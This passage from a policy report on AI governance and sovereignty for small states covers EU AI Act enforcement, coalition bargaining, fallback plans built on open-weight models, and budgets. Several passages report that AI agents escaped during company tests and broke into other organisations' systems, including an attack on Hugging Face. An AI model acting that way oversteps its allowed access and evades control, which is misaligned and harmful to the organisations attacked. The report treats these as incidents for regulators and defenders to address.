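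The report attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially the rules on training models with personal data. There was no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but its duties on developers applied only during the last ten months of the data, and nobody could yet enforce them.

Delays became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, companies did not withhold any publicly released model from the EU or Britain, though they gave some models only to selected organisations. The European market seems valuable enough that companies would rather comply than leave. The report adds that American national security concerns may now restrict European access more than European law does.

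The EU has also made concessions. A 2026 amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the amendment did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. But Schwab and colleagues note that it removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice valid for every company, so Meta can keep refusing to sign.

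The delay is weak evidence that American pressure works, because European companies also wanted one. In July 2025, executives from companies including ASML, Airbus and Mistral asked the Commission for a two-year pause.

In late August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. One set covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

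In October the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, though a spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing their replies.

This case will show how far a market's power extends. The agents escaped during the companies' own tests, and the act exempts research. Commission officials could argue that the companies had failed to assess the risks of that research, but *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the act extends that far. If the Commission wins, a rule about selling models in Europe would also cover some laboratory work in San Francisco.

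Winning would require enough staff and a willingness to withstand political pressure. The AI Office has 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and it has asked for 38 more. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

### What other governments ask of developers

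The EU is unusual in using its market this way. Schwab and colleagues spent June and July 2026 reading the laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions. They looked for provisions on general-purpose AI that covered assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning and monitoring dangerous uses, or reporting serious incidents. Outside experts checked the results for each country. The team also recorded where a full search found nothing, so a gap in the data usually means the jurisdiction has no such provision.

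The 101 documents reviewed contain 382 provisions, but only 85 are legally binding. The EU has 26 of these, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea 8. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding, and two of those apply to the companies that build models. One is the EU's and the other is in South Korea's AI law, though the paper's summary mentions only the EU's. Elsewhere, governments mostly put duties on organisations they already supervise, such as banks, public agencies and online platforms.

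Even the two laws that bind developers, the EU's and South Korea's, cover different models. South Korea's law covers a model only if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations and it also meets tests of how advanced and how dangerous it is. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore has extra duties in the EU that do not apply in South Korea. Two governments that want to press a developer together would first have to agree on which models to cover.

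Enforcement is even weaker. Of the 136 evaluation provisions, 90 let organisations evaluate themselves. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates models, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. None of the bills that would bind developers in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria has passed.

The study excludes defence, and the researchers chose the countries for variety, so the results may not hold for the rest of the world. They also based their four areas partly on EU law, which helps the EU look thorough. But that choice does not explain why so few governments have made their rules binding.

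Governments can also set conditions when they buy AI. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires suppliers to pass tests before release and again after a major update. It is not a law, but according to a Japanese expert, companies understand such guidance to mean "obey". If several governments asked for the same evidence, a developer that wanted their contracts would have to produce it. This would avoid a legislative fight, though governments are only some of a developer's customers.

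### Why members leave

Rules that several countries enforce together invite retaliation, and a superpower can direct it at one member at a time. A simple calculation shows when that member would give in. It stays if

*pV + D ≥ R*

where *V* is what the coalition's success is worth to the member, *p* is how much its staying raises the chance of success, *D* is the penalty for leaving and *R* is the cost of the retaliation it suffers if it stays.

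Suppose that a coalition's success is worth $10 billion to a country, and that the country's membership raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. Leaving would bring a $0.5 billion penalty, while staying would bring retaliation that costs the country $2 billion. Staying gives it $1 billion in expected benefit (0.1 × $10 billion) and avoids the $0.5 billion penalty. The total of $1.5 billion is less than the cost of retaliation, so the country leaves even though it wants the coalition to succeed. It would break even by staying if the other members paid it $0.5 billion from a compensation fund.

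The fund would cost the other members much less than a departure. If the coalition has ten members with the same stake, one departure costs each of the remaining nine 0.1 × $10 billion = $1 billion, or $9 billion in total. They could prevent that loss by each contributing about $56 million to the fund.

Lithuania's dispute with China is a precedent for supporting a smaller country under trade pressure. In 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under its own name, and China blocked Lithuanian exports. The European Commission approved €130 million of Lithuanian state support for the companies affected, and Taiwan offered investment and credit. The support helped, but most of it came from Lithuania and Taiwan, and other EU members did not share the cost through a common fund.

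Each member of such a fund would prefer that the others pay, and a member that wants money has reason to exaggerate its losses. If the superpower doubled its retaliation to $4 billion, the compensation would have to rise fivefold, to $2.5 billion. If it retaliated against all ten members at once, they would only be moving money among themselves.

Small states are the most likely to leave a coalition. If a country's membership raises the chance of success by only one percentage point, the expected benefit of staying (*pV*) falls to $0.1 billion, and almost any serious threat would be enough to make it leave. The coalition could let such countries go, but if many left, it would lose the large membership that made it look legitimate.

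### Why a deal on access holds together better

The calculation above applies to an agreement on safety, because everyone benefits from safe AI. If the coalition stops a company from releasing a dangerous model, it also protects countries that have left. A country that leaves gives up only the small difference its own membership would have made.

Access to AI is different because the members can refuse it to a country that leaves. Suppose the coalition has a 50% chance of success with the country and a 40% chance without it. The other numbers in the table are the same as in the first example, but there is no compensation fund.

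| Value to the country ($ billion) | Safety agreement | Access agreement |
|---|---|---|
| If it stays | 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 | 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 |
| If it leaves | 0.4 × 10 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Decision | Leaves | Stays |

The country faces the same threat and values success equally in both cases. It stays in the access agreement because it would lose the whole benefit by leaving. Retaliation would have to cost it more than $5.5 billion to make it leave, compared with $1.5 billion for the safety agreement.

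This works against threats but less well against bribes. Washington could offer the country its own access to American models in exchange for leaving the coalition. If the promise were certain to hold, leaving would be worth 10 − 0.5 = $9.5 billion, far more than staying. But a country that remembers June 2026 would not treat the promise as certain, and with these numbers it would leave only if it thought the promise more than 35% likely to hold. Washington could not make the same offer to every member without granting most of what the coalition had asked for.

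Members of an access agreement could cut off a country that leaves from shared computers, a joint model or pooled testing, but American companies would still decide who gets American models. The agreement is therefore more stable if members have built shared resources like these before threats begin.

Governments could also make it harder for countries outside a safety agreement to benefit from it. The Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer for everyone, so each country had a reason to leave the work to others. Its drafters therefore required members to stop trading the restricted chemicals with countries that stayed out, and almost every country joined. The equivalent for AI would be to share computing, models and chip equipment only with countries that accept the safety rules. Middle powers could do that with their own chipmaking machines and memory chips, but denying them to American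 companies would provoke the retaliation that the agreement was meant to withstand.

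## What a small state can do with a limited budget

A small state has little that a superpower needs, so most of its protection has to come from what it can buy. In an August 2026 analysis, Woodward and Rogoyski see no realistic way for a country with almost no AI industry to train frontier models. They recommend layering several cheaper protections, so that services get worse but keep running if the country loses access to a foreign model. Together, these protections would cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with billions for a frontier programme.

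### What each layer protects against

Diplomats have to negotiate the access guarantee, but a government can buy or organise the other layers itself. Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for domestic inference, data, national models and evaluators.

| Layer | Rough cost | What it protects against | What it does not solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference at home, on machines the government controls | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign order that shuts off a service | The supply of new chips |
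| Stored open weights | Very little, once the machines exist | A download site or hosting company that closes | Better models that developers never publish |
| Two suppliers from different producer states | Extra contracts and software work | One company's failure or one government's order | Foreign access to the data sent to them |
| Control of data | Modest, mostly legal work | Foreign access to sensitive records | Withdrawal of the model |
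| National-language models | Under $10 million each | Neglect of local needs by large developers | Tasks that need a frontier model |
| Evaluators and other specialists | Tens of millions a year | Relying on a model that nobody in the country can judge | Dangerous models in use elsewhere |
| Regional pooling | A share of a joint site | Costs too high for one country | A partner that changes its mind |

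Most of the money that governments announce for AI goes into training models, but most of the economic value and nearly all the legal exposure come from running them. A country that mainly wants to keep its services working should therefore spend on running models (inference) first.

Using two American suppliers protects a ministry if one goes bankrupt, but Washington can restrict both. The Dong-A Ilbo reports that the American defence department spreads its work over several companies' models, and argues that South Korea has a harder job because it must also avoid depending on one country. The other producer state is China, and many governments will not send official documents to a Chinese company. They can instead run a Chinese model on their own machines, where the documents stay. Mistral's models are another option, and PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the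 Frontier* reports that the company has published the weights of its Large 4.

Woodward and Rogoyski also warn against letting AI displace ordinary computer security. They write that a pound spent on the basic security of power grids and hospitals almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training a model. In 2022 Costa Rica, a country of about five million people, declared a national emergency after a ransomware gang badly damaged its government systems. A frontier model would have been of limited use to officials who had not yet dealt with stolen passwords and unpatched servers.

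### A budget for five million people

A hypothetical country with Costa Rica's population, about 5 million, might spend $100 million on inference equipment that lasts four years, or $25 million a year. Adding $20 million a year for evaluators and $5 million a year for adapting one open-weight model to its language brings the total to $50 million a year, or $10 a person. A single cluster of 100,000 chips would cost $3–5 billion, or $600–1,000 a person, excluding researchers and electricity.

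The price of that cluster works out to $30,000–50,000 per chip, so $100 million buys 2,000 to 3,300 chips, which would draw roughly 3 to 6 megawatts. Isambard-AI, Britain's best-known public AI supercomputer, draws about 5 megawatts, so this would be a serious national facility for such a small country. It would still use only a few per cent of the power of a frontier training cluster.

Ten dollars a person is slightly too low because it leaves out the engineers needed to run the site and electricity, which would add $4–8 million a year at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. Twelve dollars is a safer figure, and is still about a fiftieth of the lowest estimate for the cluster.

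The $20 million for evaluators would pay about a hundred specialists, with some money left for computing. Running the tests is cheap. Britain's AI Security Institute paid about $85 in model fees for each attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 on a long simulated cyberattack, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Most of the money goes to the people who build the simulated network and interpret the results. Countries could therefore share test networks and still run the tests themselves.

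Evaluators and an adapted model cost about the same whatever the country's population. Spread over Iceland's 390,000 people, that $25 million comes to about $64 each, compared with 50 cents each in a country of 50 million. The smallest states therefore have the most to gain from pooling these costs.

### How good the open-weight fallback is

If the United States withdrew access to its models, the hypothetical country would fall back on the best open-weight model it had stored. In the second half of 2026, that would probably have been a model from Moonshot AI's Kimi series. The most useful evidence about it comes from the joint British and American test in July, reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

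The testers gave each model a foothold in a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers and had it attack the network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which the testers estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, reached step 11. On the browser flaws, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, but it scored 32% for partial progress, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

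A government team can use the same ability to look for security holes in its own networks. With Kimi K3, the team would on average get about halfway along an attack path that a better-equipped attacker could nearly finish, which is a serious gap for a country trying to protect its power grid.

The gap is probably smaller for an ordinary customer, because the American models took the test with their safeguards off. Foreign customers have to use them with the safeguards on, which can get in the way of legitimate security work. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's own description of its model, reports results on 80 coding tasks, some of them on cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 handed 13 of the tasks to another model and refused one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked 10. Open-weight models have also been used in a real defence, by Hugging Face, which The Decoder reports used them to fend off the OpenAI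 models that attacked its systems in July.

The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, because nobody was defending it and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The test therefore shows that Kimi K3 can break into small, badly defended networks, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would do against a bank.

Estimates differ on how many months open-weight models trail closed ones. AISI found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on hacking tasks. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The American institute, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out half a year earlier. HeadTopics reports that the engineer Sebastian Raschka, who compares the models on a fixed version of one benchmark index, usually finds a gap of two to six months.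 Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out.

The gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that a more recent version of the same company's index gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 65. The article predicts a lag of up to nine months, because Chinese developers are losing access to rented American chips and American companies have made it harder to copy their models by distillation. The two rankings differ partly because the newer index added tests that Chinese models do worse on. A cautious government would plan for a fallback model about nine months behind the leading ones.

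A gap of several months matters much less for office work, and officials drafting letters or searching regulations would lose little by switching to Kimi K3. On questions about large collections of office documents, Moonshot reports 63.3 for Kimi K3, 69.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 63.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On legal research, the three models scored 44.2, 49.5 and 48.1 respectively. On a test about corporate finance documents, Kimi K3 scored 71.6 and Claude Fable 5 scored 71.8. Moonshot chose which tests to publish, but an outside evaluator produced the legal and financial scores.

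### What could go wrong with the fallback

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a disk costing a few hundred dollars, but running the model costs much more. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, puts the minimum at eight of Nvidia's large B300 chips or sixteen of the previous type. Eight B300s can barely hold the model. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran it on 32 older H100s, which it rents out together for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year.

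A national site would have enough chips for any of these. With 2,000 to 3,300 chips, the invented country could run 31 to 52 copies, using the 64 chips per copy that Moonshot recommends, and each copy can answer many requests at once. But a town council or a single hospital could not justify even one copy, so public bodies would have to share the national site.

Anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so a government security team can get the model to write attack code for a test. The developer cannot monitor a copy running on the government's machines, so the government has to do that itself.

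Woodward and Rogoyski note Moonshot's own warning that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions for its user when instructions are ambiguous. They recommend giving AI agents narrow permissions that staff can revoke, keeping them on separate parts of the network, and logging enough of their activity to notice when one goes wrong. These precautions would also have helped OpenAI in July, and any competent organisation can take them without owning a frontier model.

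In July the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July a group representing 179 founders and companies wrote to officials opposing the restrictions. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others argued in a public statement that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, argued the opposite to policymakers that same week.

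The founders' letter distinguishes between a model that a Chinese company operates remotely and a downloaded copy that a domestic organisation runs, and it accepts stricter rules for the remote kind in government and critical infrastructure. If Washington adopted that distinction, the small state's own copy would be less likely to face the stricter rules.

Kimi K3's licence requires a business that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in a year (Willison 2026). A ministry that runs its own copy would not need one, but a national cloud company that sold the model to ministries might. Interconnected points out that such agreements make American companies easier to restrict, because the Commerce Department can block transactions with companies from countries it treats as foreign adversaries. A sanctions listing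 of Moonshot would forbid the agreements entirely.

These measures would mainly bind American companies, but some of those companies run data centres in small states. An order from Washington could therefore cut off a ministry that rented Kimi K3 from an American cloud, just as it could cut off access to Claude. Washington could also make chip sales or restored access conditional on giving up Chinese models. SK Telecom's loss of Mythos makes this plausible.

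Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves and keep enough machines to run them, rather than rely on a website or a hosted service. A hosted service can also run out of computing power. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for this reason three days after it unveiled Kimi K3. Customers cut off by an American order would probably all apply to the same few services at once.

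Storage is so cheap that a government should keep several open-weight models from different countries and replace them as better ones appear. If using Chinese models became politically impossible, it could switch to a French or American one that it had already tested. Open-weight models from outside China are generally weaker, so the government would lose some capability.

### A repeat of June 2026, service by service

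Suppose the June order is repeated, and on a Friday evening one American company has to withdraw its two newest models from everyone. The invented country has spent its money as described above.

A small state can adapt one model for use across its public services. Doctors can use it to draft discharge letters, and courts can use it for translation. If patient records may not leave the country, the model can run on the government's machines.

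If a provider withdraws the model that a tax office uses to answer taxpayers' questions, the office can move to another supplier that evening, provided its engineers built the software to allow swapping models. They also need to have tested both models on the same few hundred questions beforehand, because the new model may respond incorrectly to an instruction that worked with the old one. Without this test, the office could spend weeks finding out which answers had changed. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to regularly test switching to a domestically run model, at least for services that matter to security.

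The national cybersecurity team is in the worst position. Its home model, Kimi K3, can do the routine work but is much worse than the withdrawn model the team had used to search for unknown flaws in the software that controls the power grid. An attacker with another frontier model may find a flaw the team now misses. Home equipment cannot make up for this, so emergency access for defenders is the guarantee most worth a small state's diplomatic effort.

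The plan mostly leaves out private companies because the government has too few machines to serve the whole economy. A software firm that had built its work around the withdrawn model would have to stop in the middle of a job, as some did in June. The government can still help beforehand by publishing a template contract with a notice period and by requiring banks and electricity companies to have a second AI supplier.

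If the order covered every American developer, the tax office and everyone else might have to move their work to domestic computers, and the government would need to have decided in advance which services would get priority. A ban on chip sales would cause damage slowly, because the country replaces only about a quarter of its equipment each year.

### A rule for dividing the money

The invented budget spends half its money on machines and nothing on data, and that split is a guess. In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) propose a way to calculate the right balance. They work for the consulting firm Accenture but write in a personal capacity. They divide spending into data, compute, models and norms, where "norms" means making AI fit a country's languages, laws and values. The evaluators' work falls mostly under norms.

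Each area gets a score between 0 and 1. For data, compute and norms the score is

*1 − e^(−ax)*

where *x* is the spending and *a* is how much each dollar achieves. The score climbs quickly at first and then levels off. A country's sovereignty is the weighted average of the four scores. To make it as high as possible, a government should keep spending until the next dollar adds the same amount in every area. If a dollar added more in data than in compute, moving one across would raise the total. An area where even the first dollar adds too little should get nothing.

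The models score has an extra term that rises with data and compute together. Chips without useful data add nothing to this term, and neither does data without chips to process it. Singh and Sengupta therefore recommend that India match every rupee it spends on language data with booked time on public chips. They suggest aiming to use the chips more than 75% of the time, with over 40% of the booked hours tied to Indian-language datasets.

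This example divides the $50 million budget using invented numbers. It weights the four areas equally and leaves out the extra term for now. It assumes that reaching 63% of a full score takes $10 million a year each for data and norms, $25 million for compute, and $5 million for an adapted model. A frontier model would need $1 billion. The table shows the best division of the money under these assumptions.

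| Assumption | Data ($ million) | Compute | Models | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country adapts an existing model | 14 | 12 | 10 | 14 |
| It tries to train a frontier model | 16 | 18 | 0 | 16 |
| It adapts a model, and each dollar of compute achieves half as much | 17 | 4 | 12 | 17 |

The rule allocates no money to a frontier model, which agrees with Woodward and Rogoyski. That would change only if the country could get 63% of the way with about $50 million a year instead of $1 billion. The rule also favours spending on data, which the invented budget neglected.

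The amount for compute is much less reliable. Changing one guess cut it from $12 million to $4 million, and including the extra term at moderate strength would raise it again to about $9 million. Nobody has measured the formula's inputs for any country. Singh and Sengupta note that India does not regularly publish how much researchers use its public chips or what an hour on them costs, so the formula cannot be filled in even for a large national programme.

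The rule also has a flaw for a country worried about being cut off. Because it adds the four scores together, a high score for data can make up for a lack of machines. If compute needed $65 million a year to reach 63%, the rule would allocate nothing to it, and the country would have stored weights but no way to run them. A government should first buy enough machines for its essential services, and use the rule only to divide the rest of the budget.

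Singh and Sengupta argue that a country should add foreign technology connections until the benefit of the next one equals the risk it brings. They advise India to keep importing chips and joining open-source projects, but to run sensitive public services on domestic machines and insist on exit terms in its cloud contracts.

Singh and Sengupta also adjust for the cost of raising money. Economists have estimated that each extra rupee of Indian tax costs the economy between 1.54 and 2.17 rupees, and Singh and Sengupta use this to set a threshold of 2.2 to 3.1 that a programme's benefits must exceed. The principle is sound, and it means a poor country should pay for fewer layers than a rich one. But a point of sovereignty has no price, so officials would still have to decide how much one was worth.

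### Singapore, Estonia and Kenya

No real country follows the whole strategy, but several small states have built parts of it.

Singapore has the most complete set of measures. In 2024 its government promised more than S$1 billion over five years for AI computing, training and industry, or about US$25 a year for each of its six million people. This is well above the invented country's budget. Singapore had already started SEA-LION, a S$70 million programme to build language models for Southeast Asia. Its researchers trained the first versions from scratch, and these were small, with 3 and 7 billion weights. Later versions adapt Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, which come from both producer states. Because it uses several suppliers, Singapore can change its base model if one of them stops publishing.

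Singapore's testing institute helps write tests that other governments use. But the country's access to chips remains vulnerable because of the American licence rule of November.

Estonia has about 1.4 million people and relies more on sharing. It is one of the European countries that own LUMI, a supercomputer in northern Finland, so its scientists can use thousands of AI chips that Estonia could not have bought alone. Researchers at the University of Tartu adapted a small version of Llama to Estonian.

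A government that stores model weights could keep a backup abroad in case its home data centre fails. Estonia has kept backups of its most important government databases in Luxembourg since 2018, under an agreement that gives the site protection similar to an embassy's. Model weights stored this way would be useful there only if the government also had chips at the site or a right to use somebody else's.

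Estonia's schools are much more dependent. In September 2025 the government began giving about 20,000 pupils and 3,000 teachers access to ChatGPT. This was a sensible way to get AI into classrooms quickly, and a few weeks without it would be more a nuisance than an emergency. But pupils and teachers come to rely on particular products, and the Estonian government cannot control whether OpenAI's best models stay available. It could run a yearly drill in which schools use an open-weight model for a week.

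Kenya has a large population, well over 50 million, but it has little influence on producer states and far less money per person than Singapore. A $50 million programme would cost it about $1 a person. That money would have to come from a budget that also pays for clinics and heavy debts, so Singh and Sengupta's bar would exclude more layers in Kenya than in Singapore.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe Kenya's approach as negotiated interdependence. Kenya has plentiful geothermal power, and in May 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42 announced a plan for a data centre there as part of a $1 billion package. The country would still depend on foreign platforms and hardware. Microsoft would have to obey an American order to cut off service from a site it ran in Kenya, just as it would in Virginia, so hosting the site would not protect Kenyan hospitals.

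Kenya could improve that bargain by asking to be paid partly in machines that a Kenyan agency would own and operate at the same site, with open weights stored and ready to run. At the prices above, 64 chips would cost $2–3 million and could run one copy of a model like Kimi K3. Kenya could also offer the testing network evaluators who can judge whether a model's safeguards work in Kiswahili, a skill that money cannot easily buy. In exchange, it could receive training and access to other members' test networks, which would give it a share of an evaluation programme it could not afford alone.
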